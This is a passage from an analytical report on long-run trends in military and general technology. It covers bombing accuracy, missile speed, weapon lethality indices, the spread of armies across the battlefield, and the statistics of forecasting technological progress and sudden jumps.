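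Progress also depended on what armies wanted. The American 155 mm howitzers of 1942 and 1963 had the same range, 14.6 km. *Lessons Learned and Unlearned* (Deveraux, 2020), a study of American artillery since 1945, concludes that foreign threats were the main cause of change apart from combat itself, ahead of new technology.

### Accuracy before and after guidance

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the bombs or shells fall. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Daylight Precision Bombing* (2008) reports that American bombardiers practicing from 15,000 feet in 1940 had an average error of 400 feet. In combat over Europe in 1943, the average error was 1,200 feet, and only 16 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point.

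Those two figures for 1943 are inconsistent. If misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share of bombs that land within a distance *r* is 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²). A CEP of 1,200 feet would put 38 percent of bombs within 1,000 feet, while 16 percent implies a CEP of about 2,000 feet. By 1945 the best results had improved to 60 percent within 1,000 feet, a CEP of about 870 feet, partly because the bombers flew much lower.

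Satellite guidance entered combat in 1999 with the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The US Air Force required a CEP of 43 feet and measured about 16 feet in tests. A fall in CEP from 1,200 feet in 1943 to 16 feet in 1999 is just over six halvings, or one every nine years. Using the required 43 feet instead of the test result gives one halving every twelve years. Using the test result but starting from 2,000 feet gives one every eight years.

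These averages include a sudden jump in bombing accuracy from laser guidance. Richard Hallion, a US Air Force historian, put the CEP of unguided bombs at about 400 feet in Vietnam and 200 feet in the 1991 Gulf War. Starting from 1,200 feet in 1943, the unguided error halved every 19 years. The first laser-guided bombs, which the Air Force tried in Vietnam in 1968, had a CEP of about 20 feet. Guidance therefore cut the error twentyfold, which would have taken about 80 years at the unguided pace. If we instead use Hallion's own Second World War figure of 3,300 feet, the unguided error halved every 12 years and the jump was equivalent to about 50 years of progress. Guided bombs have improved much more slowly since. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an error of 10 feet for the 1990s, which is one halving in more than twenty years. JDAM was slightly less accurate than that, but it worked through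 cloud and cost less.

In his history *Precision Guided Munitions*, Gillespie (2002) argues that these weapons came from a deliberate effort by the armed forces, the government and industry, and were not a natural consequence of technical change. Lasers and integrated circuits made that effort feasible. Texas Instruments, a chipmaker, built the first laser-guided bomb. This is a good example of what Brooks called riding someone else's exponentials, but decades of exponential growth in chips produced a single large step in bombing.

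The gains from greater accuracy also level off. Against a small target, halving the error cuts the number of bombs needed to about a quarter. But a 500-pound bomb of the Second World War had a lethal radius of 60 to 90 feet, so once the error is well below that, one bomb is usually enough. Further improvements in accuracy mainly allow the use of a smaller bomb.

Guidance produced a similar jump in the accuracy of artillery. Unguided 155 mm shells typically have a CEP of 200 to 300 metres at long range. A guidance kit that replaces the fuse reduces this to less than 50 metres. The guided Excalibur shell, which the US Army first fired in combat in 2007, reduces it to about 4 metres, which is about six halvings of the unguided shell's error.

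An enemy can reverse this gain in accuracy, unlike a gain in transistor density. The Excalibur shell relies on satellite signals, which Russian forces in Ukraine learned to jam. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the shell's success rate there had fallen from 70 percent to 6 percent within six weeks.

### Speed of delivery across the Atlantic

A third single measure shows an even larger jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* is part of a series on discontinuities, sudden advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. It tracks the speed of the fastest vehicle that could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic, whether or not anyone used it that way. Ships and then crewed aircraft held the record until the late 1950s. A British bomber made the first non-stop flight in 1919 at 106 knots, and a Lockheed Constellation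 reached 288 knots in 1945. In 1957 the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, could cover the distance at roughly 10,000 knots.

AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 500 years of earlier progress. The researchers had not thoroughly checked their data and were unsure of the missile's speed, but they calculated that even 2,314 knots, which is too slow for a missile to cross the ocean, would have equaled a hundred years of progress.

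The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumed trend. The speed record doubled about every 15 years between 1884, when the steamship *Oregon* crossed the Atlantic at 18.6 knots, and 1945. The R-7 missile arrived about 70 years earlier than that exponential trend would predict, and more than 2,000 years earlier than a straight line through the same two points would predict. On either assumption, a forecaster in 1950 who extrapolated from aircraft speed records would not have predicted the missile.

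The record speed doubled every eight years on average from 1884 to 1957, but it has not doubled in the seven decades since. AI Impacts found that modern missiles are not much faster than the first ones probably were, because they already travel at close to orbital speed.

### A composite measure for small arms

In *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, Perconti and Leslie looked for regular growth over a much longer period, using data on about 120 infantry weapons from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. No single property showed a regular trend. Muzzle energy is the energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon, calculated as half its mass times the square of its velocity. The table shows the muzzle energy of six weapons from their data.

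| Weapon | Year | Muzzle energy (joules) | Shots per minute | Effective range (metres) | Composite score relative to the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 113 | 5 | 75 | 2.9 times |
| Handgonne (early hand cannon) | 1350 | 422 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.3 times |
| Wheel-lock musket | 1595 | 3,119 | 1 | 75 | 3.5 times |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 3,352 | 3 | 75 | 0.6 times |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 1,891 | 7 | 270 | 0.4 times |
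| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 1,661 | 700 | 550 | 0.4 times |

Projectile energy rose thirtyfold between the longbow and the Brown Bess musket, and then halved. Range was the same in 1722 as in 1180. Rate of fire fell when guns replaced bows and took centuries to recover.

Kott and colleagues therefore searched for a combination of properties that did grow regularly, and called it a "figure of regularity". The method comes from a 1973 study of jet engines. It multiplies the properties together, each raised to some power, and chooses the powers so that the product follows a smooth curve over time. The version they preferred is

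V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39,

where *V* is muzzle velocity, *D* effective range, *M* projectile mass and *R* rate of fire. Its logarithm rises with the square of the number of years since 1200, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. It works out at about 180 years in 1300, 30 years in 1800 and 22 years in 2018. As the last column of the table shows, individual weapons can still be more than three times above or below the curve.

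A search like this can establish that the properties of weapons, taken together, indicate roughly when they were designed, which need not have been true. The researchers also ran a hindcast, in which they fitted the formula only to weapons from before 1800, and then from before 1900, and compared its predictions with later weapons. The average error was 11 percent for the preferred curve. If that is an error in the logarithm, which seems likely, it means a factor of four or five for a modern rifle. The test is also easier than a true forecast, because the researchers already knew how weapons had developed when they chose the four properties and the types of curve.

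The researchers chose the combination for its regularity, so the search cannot show that weapons became more useful at this rate. They left open whether the combination measures performance, and warned that a higher score does not by itself make a weapon better. The doubling time is also partly a convention, because they fixed the power of velocity at 2 to make the formula resemble kinetic energy. If they had fixed it at 1 and halved the other powers, the formula would have fit equally well, but every doubling time would have been twice as long.

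The data also provide little evidence about the type of growth. In *Anticipating the Next Technology*, the published version of the study, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021) describe five growth curves, one exponential and four faster, that each explained between 94 and 96 percent of the variation. But the exponent on rate of fire ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 across the five formulas. They rejected the plain exponential largely because its exponent of 0.02 seemed implausible given how hard designers worked to make guns fire faster.

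Their forecast for 2050 shows the risk. They compared the curve's value in 2050 with the best existing weapon and found that small arms would have to improve about sixfold. They then added up the gains expected from developments under way, such as computerised aiming and heavier bullets, reached almost exactly that figure, and took it as support for the forecast. But the best existing weapon was already well below the curve, which had passed that weapon's score around 1991. Nearly half of the forecast improvement, on a logarithmic scale, would go to bringing rifles up to the curve's 2018 value.

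### Kott's curve from bowmen to tanks

A companion study, *Toward universal laws of technology evolution* (Kott, 2020), covers a wider range of weapons, "mobile direct-fire systems" from 1300 to 2015, which include foot soldiers, cavalry, horse artillery, anti-tank guns and tanks. The key quantity, explained in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019), is the most kinetic energy that a system can direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of its own mass. This quantity doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Kott attributes the faster growth to the Industrial Revolution and the political upheavals of the period.

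Besides projectile energy, the full formula includes the system's mass, speed, effective range, crew and rate of fire, according to Army Research Laboratory's *Army research uncovers law-like progression of weapons technologies* (2019). Mass is included so that a 70-kilogram bowman and a 60-tonne tank can share one curve, much as biologists relate the metabolism of a mouse to that of an elephant.

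On the energy measure, small arms have improved through a higher rate of fire. A soldier firing a Brown Bess three times a minute delivers 168 watts. An M27 firing 700 rounds a minute delivers about 19,400 watts, 116 times as much, although each bullet carries half the energy. British infantry still carried the Brown Bess in the 1830s, and doubling every 15 years from then until 2008 would give a rise of about 3,000-fold. Either the other terms in the formula account for the difference, or infantry firepower has grown more slowly than tank firepower.

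Even the 116-fold gain is largely theoretical. *Data Used for the ARL Paper* (Lawrence, 2019) pointed out that Kott used cyclic rates of fire, the speed at which the mechanism can run, when soldiers can sustain far less. At that speed, the M27 empties its 30-round magazine in under three seconds. At the M27's sustained rate of 36 rounds a minute, the gain over the Brown Bess is about sixfold. Lawrence also found an invented projectile in the data for one of the 195 weapon systems, a seventeenth-century cavalryman with a gun and a sword. The projectile's energy lies between that of a bullet and a sword stroke, and it is "fired" 30 times a minute.

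If the 15-year doubling time is right, firepower per unit of mass grows about threefold in 25 years. Over the same period, transistor counts grow 5,800-fold at the pace of Moore's law. Both trends are exponential, but assuming that firepower grows as fast as transistor counts would overestimate its growth over those 25 years by a factor of nearly 2,000.

Kott argues, as Kurzweil did for computing, that a succession of new technologies keeps the curve steady. But the curve tracks kinetic energy per second, which does not capture the effect of every new weapon. Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050* reports that Kott used the curve to predict soldiers in powered exoskeletons with heavy machine guns and 70-tonne tanks with howitzer-sized cannon. He acknowledged that the model could not predict advances such as directed-energy weapons, and it could not predict cheap drones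 either. A drone that drops a grenade scores very poorly on kinetic energy per second, but by early 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment in Ukraine.

### Lethality indices

Other composite measures give far higher growth rates. The Strategist's *(Another) graph of the week* (2012) says that weapons became a hundred million times more effective in the twentieth century, which is a doubling every 3.8 years. It measures the energy a weapon delivers per unit of time and per unit of solid angle (the size of the cone into which its shots scatter), so it combines destructive power, speed of delivery and accuracy.

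When a measure multiplies several quantities, their growth rates add. Accuracy counts twice because the solid angle shrinks with the square of the error. If a weapon's error halves every nine years, as bombing error did on average, its score doubles every four and a half years even if nothing else improves. Replacing a one-ton bomb with a one-megaton warhead adds twenty doublings at once. The hundred-million-fold figure is arithmetically possible, but it reflects a few very large changes more than steady progress.

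Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel and historian, built an earlier index for the 1964 lethality study. Lawrence (2020), in *Technological Advancement Lessons from History?*, describes Kott's work as in many respects Dupuy's graph brought forward in time. For a simple weapon, Dupuy's index is the product of six factors:

- the number of strikes it can make in an hour;
- the number of people each strike could hit;
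- the chance that a hit disables someone;
- a range factor, 1 + √(range in thousands of yards);
- accuracy, up to a maximum of 1;
- reliability, also up to a maximum of 1.

A sword scores 20 on Dupuy's index because it can strike 100 times an hour and one blow in five disables an opponent. For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy added up the index values of the weapons on board, multiplied the total by the square root of the vehicle's speed in miles per hour, and added an allowance for its ability to survive hits.

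The index barely rose for two thousand years. A longbow scores 34, an early firearm 10 and a seventeenth-century musket 19. The American 1903 magazine rifle scores 778, a Second World War machine gun about 17,900, and a one-megaton nuclear weapon 661.5 million.

The doubling time depends on which weapons are included. The index doubled every 15 years between the French 75 mm gun of 1897, which scores 340,000, and a Second World War fighter-bomber, which scores about 3 million. If the series ends with the megaton weapon of the 1950s, the index doubled about every five years.

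Much of the rise also depends on Dupuy's assumption that people stand packed together, each occupying four square feet. On that assumption, the French gun's shell could hit 675 people and an eighteenth-century cannonball only 12. Soldiers under fire from explosive shells do not stand that close together.

### Why casualty rates fell

Dupuy found that daily casualty rates in battle did not rise as weapons became deadlier. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* summarises his finding that average daily rates have fallen since 1600, apart from some exceptions in the nineteenth century, while lethality has risen enormously. Dupuy's main explanation was that armies changed how they fought, above all by spreading out. He later estimated that 100,000 soldiers occupied about 20 square kilometres in the Napoleonic Wars, 250 in the First World War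 and 2,750 in the Second. The area doubled about every 20 years between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War.

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization proposed a rule of thumb for dispersing armies as weapons become more lethal. An army should occupy at least one square mile for every million points of its combined lethality index, while staying compact enough for its reserves to reach any part of the area in about four hours. Dispersion kept up with lethality in the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War but lagged behind in the American Civil War and the First World War, which were both exceptionally bloody. The researchers called these calculations crude and tentative, and the comparison covers only four wars.

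Factors other than dispersion may explain part of the decline. Modern battles last for weeks, with many quiet days, and a larger share of each army works behind the front. The 1964 study noted that large forces tend to lose a smaller percentage of their soldiers than small ones, and armies grew over much of the period.

However, a direct comparison of weapons in battle supports the main point. On Dupuy's index, the mid-nineteenth-century rifle was 3.3 times as lethal as the flintlock musket, but from the casualties in eight Napoleonic and eight Civil War battles, Dupuy estimated that it was only 1.84 times as lethal in practice. The average cannon became less than a third as lethal as before, because longer-ranged rifles kept the armies further apart.

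The 1964 study also found that armies took about 20 years after first adopting a weapon to make full use of it in their tactics, even when conditions were favourable. This lag had hardly changed in a century, although new weapons were appearing faster and faster.

### Forecasting one technology at a time

In *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000), Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at Brookings, assessed 29 kinds of military technology separately instead of using a general curve. They ranged from sensors and computers to engines, armour and explosives. For each, he considered what physics allowed, what laboratories were working on and how long the results would take to reach the field. He then rated likely progress by 2020 as moderate, high or revolutionary, and gave the top rating only to computer hardware and software.

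This method needs no common measure for a radar and a rifle, and it can show one technology stalling while another advances quickly. A single growth rate could not have described both the remotely piloted aircraft and the missile defences in O'Hanlon's 2018 review for Brookings. The ratings are judgements, however, and "high" progress has no doubling time, so a reader cannot check it as precisely as a curve. Kott and colleagues nevertheless put the accuracy of such forecasts at 70 to 80 percent.

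## Comparisons across many technologies, and tests of trend forecasts

Writers on exponential growth often chose chips, radio links and guns because those technologies had striking records. Several research groups have instead pooled data on dozens or hundreds of technologies. Their results show how widely rates of improvement differ and how far a forecaster can trust a trend that has held so far.

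### Six forecasting rules and 62 technologies

The generalised Moore's law is the hypothesis that most technologies improve exponentially with time, each at its own rate. The main alternative is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units made, doubles. If the percentage is 20 and a unit costs $100 after the first thousand are made, the cost will be $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand.

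In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these two rules and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. For each technology, they had a record of inflation-adjusted unit costs covering 10 to 39 years. They compared the rules by hindcasting from many different starting years in each record.

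| Rule | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Total production to date | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Total production up to a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Generalised Moore | Time | Slightly worse, mainly in long forecasts |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse in short forecasts |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and current production | Worse in long forecasts |
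| Nordhaus | Total production and time | Dropped because of large, erratic errors |

Nordhaus's rule fitted past costs well but forecast badly. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a formula has enough adjustable parts to follow the noise in old data. The choice among the other five rules mattered little. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law performed almost equally well because production of nearly every technology in the set also grew exponentially. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and the two rules usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Their forecasts would diverge if production stopped growing exponentially. If nobody bought robots, for example, their cost would stop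 falling under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under the generalised Moore's law. The 62 records contain too few such cases to show which rule is right.

Nagy and colleagues also used data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of solar power. They expected electricity from rooftop panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. Large solar plants cost about two-thirds as much per kilowatt-hour, so the forecast for them was 4 cents in 2020. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the world average for new large plants that year at 5.7 cents, well within the expected error.

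### How much the rates differ

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 technological domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. Performance rose nearly exponentially over time in all 28. Fewer than half showed an equally good relationship between performance and the number of patents. Magee and colleagues concluded that the generalised Moore's law describes long-term progress better when designs keep changing, while Wright's law may suit a single design made in one factory.

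Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, report that performance in measured domains improves at rates from 3.1 to 65 percent a year. At the slowest rate, performance doubles in almost 23 years. At the fastest, it doubles in 17 months if the rate compounds once a year, or in 13 months if 65 percent is a coefficient in a continuous exponential, like the wireless rates of Amaya and Magee.

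Measured improvement rates exist for only about 30 technology domains, which cover less than 15 percent of US patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 domains. They estimated each domain's improvement rate from the average centrality of its patents, a measure of their importance in the patent citation network. The link between centrality and improvement rate is based on the domains with measured rates.

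According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, estimated improvement rates range from 2 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216 percent for a type of software that exchanges information over several channels. More than 80 percent of domains improve by less than 25 percent a year. Those that improve faster than chips mostly rely on software and algorithms.

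None of the 1,757 domains is called "robots" or "artificial intelligence". The closest are electric motors, image analysis and semiconductors. Every rate in the table is compounded annually.

| Domain | Rate per year | Doubling time | Growth in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest patent-based estimate | 2% | 35 years | 1.6-fold |
| Slowest measured domain | 3.1% | 23 years | 2.1-fold |
| Electric motors (patent-based) | 8.8% | 8.2 years | 8-fold |
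| Upper bound for over 80% of domains (patent-based) | 25% | 3.1 years | 265-fold |
| Image analysis (patent-based) | 42.1% | 2 years | 6,500-fold |
| Semiconductors (patent-based) | 42.6% | 2 years | 7,100-fold |
| Fastest measured domain | 65% | 17 months | 270,000-fold |
| Fastest patent-based estimate | 216% | 7 months | 3-trillion-fold |

If these estimates are roughly right, a robot's chips and vision software improve several thousandfold in the time its motors improve eightfold.

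The fastest patent-based rates are also the least certain. They are for software, and Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods, so there is little data to check them against. The highest estimate is more than three times the highest measured rate. The team also has a commercial interest in the method, having founded a company to develop and market it.

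### How forecast errors grow

A growth rate is of limited use without some idea of how wrong the forecast could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this. They treat the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift μ is the average change per year, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The random shocks n(t) have a standard deviation of *K*, and in a random walk they accumulate. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 20 percent more expensive than expected this year, the expected price in every later year also rises by 20 percent. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the data treats such a deviation as temporary.

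To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the last *m* years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks arrive every year, and τ of them have a combined variance of K²τ.
- The estimated drift averages only *m* noisy changes, so it has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies this mistake by τ, which adds K²τ²/m to the variance.

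The total error variance is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m).

With 5 years of data, a forecast five years ahead has an error variance of *K*²(5 + 25/5) = 10*K*². With 50 years of data, the variance is *K*²(5 + 25/50) = 5.5*K*². Farmer and Lafond estimated the noise level *K* at 0.15 for solar panels, which makes a typical error (one standard deviation) a factor of 1.6 with the short record and 1.4 with the long one. The difference is much larger in longer forecasts. Twenty years ahead, the variances are 100*K*² and 28*K*², and the typical errors are factors of 4.5 and 2.2.

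These figures assume that the forecaster knows *K*. A forecaster who estimates *K* from the same *m* years of data should multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This doubles the error for 5 years of data, to 20 times the estimated K², but barely changes it for 50 years, where it becomes 5.7 times the estimated K².

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with about 6,400 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice what the simple formula implies, because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. A version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well, although Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the effect to produce the match. Beyond 11 years, progress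 tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but few records were long enough to test this.

They also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier. *K* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. For a technology whose cost halves every year, *K* is about 0.55. The central forecast is then a 32-fold fall in five years, but with five years of data, the range within one standard deviation runs from a 6-fold to a 180-fold fall. Even when a steep exponential trend is real, it can therefore be a poor guide to the size of the change.

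"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" used 33 years of data to forecast that the price of solar panels would keep falling by about 10 percent a year from 82 cents per watt in 2013, with a 5 percent chance that it would be no lower in 2030. At that rate, the price would have been about 27 cents in 2024. Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents that year, or roughly 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The forecast was more than three times the actual price, an error of about 1.6 standard deviations under the paper's model, which is unusual but not extreme. The cost of solar electricity stayed closer to its forecast, partly because a power plant also needs land, wiring and labour, whose costs fall more slowly than those of panels.

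### Sudden jumps

A random walk with modest yearly shocks makes events like the arrival of the intercontinental missile unlikely. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises AI Impacts' search for such events in 37 technological trends (38 in the project's tables). The researchers found ten events that each clearly produced more progress at once than the earlier trend would have produced in a century. The table gives the sizes of these jumps from the project's main page (AI Impacts, 2015), which the researchers updated until 2021.

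| Event | Year | Record | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of a structure | More than 100 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Size of a ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
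| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

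Another five events were clearly worth between 10 and 100 years of progress. A further 48 departed from the extrapolated trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too irregular for the departure to mean much.

About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large jump in any year, or about 2.5 percent over 25 years, but these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats the frequency as a loose upper bound for similar trends. On the other hand, the yearly average includes many centuries of slow early history, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

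The choice of measure and curve matters here too. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships of the period had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. It was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

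Some jumps were easier to foresee than the main record suggests. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. Once their range was sufficient, the transatlantic speed record reflected all those years of gains at once. A forecaster who tracked aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted the jump.

Jumps also tended to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump, though she checked this only quickly. The superconductor record had risen by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and rose by 5.7 degrees a year around it. The project's two measures of AI, chess ratings and image-recognition accuracy, showed no jump worth ten years of progress, although the image data covered only two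 years before the breakthrough that the researchers were testing.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Many forecasts give no growth rate and state only that some technology will exist by a certain date. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked 81 such statements about ground warfare. They came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer and O'Hanlon's book, which supplied the most statements. Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the US Army, rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them rating each statement.

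Kott later reported that the forecasts were 76 percent true on average. The average was 87 percent for information technologies, which included sensing, command systems and electronic warfare, and 65 percent for physical ones, which included weapons, vehicles and protection. When the experts judged only whether a forecast pointed in a promising direction and had seen significant progress, 89 percent of the forecasts qualified.

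The standard for "true" was lenient. A technology counted if any developed country had a prototype that had passed its tests, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. Seven of nine experts gave the highest score to the forecast that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, although no army had replaced its crewed scout vehicles with robots. Another forecast was for a laser-guided tank munition, but Soviet tanks had been able to fire laser-guided missiles from their guns since the 1980s. Kott and Perconti were stricter in one respect, because they removed the forecasters' caveats, so "may be possible if research succeeds" became "will be available".

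Other tests used different standards and produced very different scores. Kott and Perconti cite a 2002 review by Albright of forecasts made in 1967, and a 2013 study by Fye and coworkers that counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date. Funk's *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) used sales to judge the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's Technology Review picked between 2001 and 2005.

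| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | Working system exists | 76% |
| Fye and coworkers | Technology forecasts up to 10 years ahead | Date correct to within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| Fye and coworkers | Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | Date correct to within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
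| Albright | 1967 forecasts for 2000 | Judged correct | About 80% in computing and communications, under 50% elsewhere |
| Funk | 33 breakthrough picks | Annual sales above $10 billion, mostly in 2015 | 4 of 33 |

Forecasters seem to be much better at predicting what engineers will be able to build than when it will arrive or how many people will buy it. The picks Funk studied included natural language processing, which had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion when he counted but later led to AI chatbots. The magazine never picked tablet computers or cloud computing, and its only early pick related to smartphones was cell-phone viruses.

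Albright's review and Kott and Perconti's study covered different decades and subjects, but both found that forecasts about information technologies came true more often than forecasts about physical ones. Robots depend on both kinds of technology. Forecasts about their sensors and control software belong to the more reliable group, and forecasts about their bodies, armour and weapons to the less reliable one. This difference does not show that physical technologies improved more slowly, because forecasters may have expected too much of them.

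### Which trends get measured and named

The results of all these studies depend on which technologies the researchers could include. Nagy and colleagues used every technology for which they found at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data. Products that fail early rarely leave such a record, so their sample of 62 technologies probably includes too many successes.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. The 13 included crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14 percent a year in their data. Dropping them made sense in a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, and a forecaster partway through that record would not have had the later data. Their error formula therefore describes technologies that kept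 improving, and may be too optimistic for one that may or may not do so.

Chance adds to the problem. If a technology's cost falls by 10 percent a year on average with a *K* of 0.15, about one five-year record in six will show a fall of roughly 16 percent a year or more. Anyone who searches many short records for the steepest trend will tend to pick technologies whose costs fell unusually fast by chance, and their progress will then appear to slow.

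Named laws are especially prone to this bias because people name trends that impress them. Gilder's and Butters's laws date from the 1990s, when network speeds were growing unusually fast, and both trends slowed within a few years.

No famous law describes airliner speed, which rose quickly and then levelled off. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles per hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 600. If speed had continued to triple every 22 years, airliners in 2026 would fly at about 18,000 miles per hour, fast enough to stay in orbit. Instead, they cruise at about the same speed as the 707. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel and attracted so few passengers that no airline replaced it.

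The patent-based study largely avoids this kind of selection, because it covers nearly all patented technologies, whether or not anyone had noticed their progress. The typical rate of progress it finds is much lower than the rates in the famous examples. But the study estimates a single rate for each domain, so it cannot show how often trends stop.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects eleven series in which progress stalled or slowed sharply. The series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. The researchers identified the plateaus by eye and chose the series as examples, so the figures don't measure how common plateaus are in general. A plateau can follow very rapid growth. For example, lasers raised the record for light intensity ten-billion-fold in the 16 years to 1976, and the record then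 stood for 19 years.

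## Theories of why improvement compounds and why it stops

Whether robots and AI will improve as steadily as chips did depends on what sustained past steady trends and whether the same causes apply to them. Engineers, physicists and economists have proposed several causes, as well as reasons why exponential growth slows.

### From Wright's law to Moore's law

Wright's law makes cost depend on production, and the generalised Moore's law makes it depend on time. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the first law implies the second whenever production grows exponentially. Let *c* be the cost of a unit and *Q* cumulative production. Wright's law is

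c = A × Q^(−w),

where *A* and *w* are constants. If cumulative production grows exponentially from Q₀ at rate *g*, then Q = Q₀e^(gt), and substitution gives

c = A × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt).

The first two factors are constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate *wg*.

Cost typically falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, which makes *w* about 0.32. At that rate, cost halves after 3.1 doublings, when cumulative production has grown 8.6-fold. How many years that takes depends on how fast production grows.

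| Growth of cumulative production per year | Time for cost to halve | Time for cost to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 years | 147 years |
| 10% | 23 years | 75 years |
| 30% | 8 years | 27 years |
| 100% | 3 years | 10 years |

If factories make the same number of units every year, progress keeps slowing. After ten years of constant output, a product's cost would take another 76 years to halve, and 655 more to halve again.

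Nagy and colleagues checked Sahal's argument on their 62 technologies. For each one, they divided the rate at which cost fell by the rate at which production grew, and the result closely matched the value of *w* they got by comparing cost with production directly. This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that producing more makes things cheaper.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* acknowledges that causation could run the other way, because lower prices attract more buyers. Suppose a product gets cheaper for reasons unrelated to production, and each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by about 3 percent. Cost will then fall by about 20 percent per doubling of production, even if the makers learned nothing from making it.

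Wartime factories offer a better test, because military need largely determined their output. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites a study of military products in the Second World War, in which growing experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If the same were true of robots, larger government orders would make their costs fall faster, but by less than a simple reading of Wright's law suggests.

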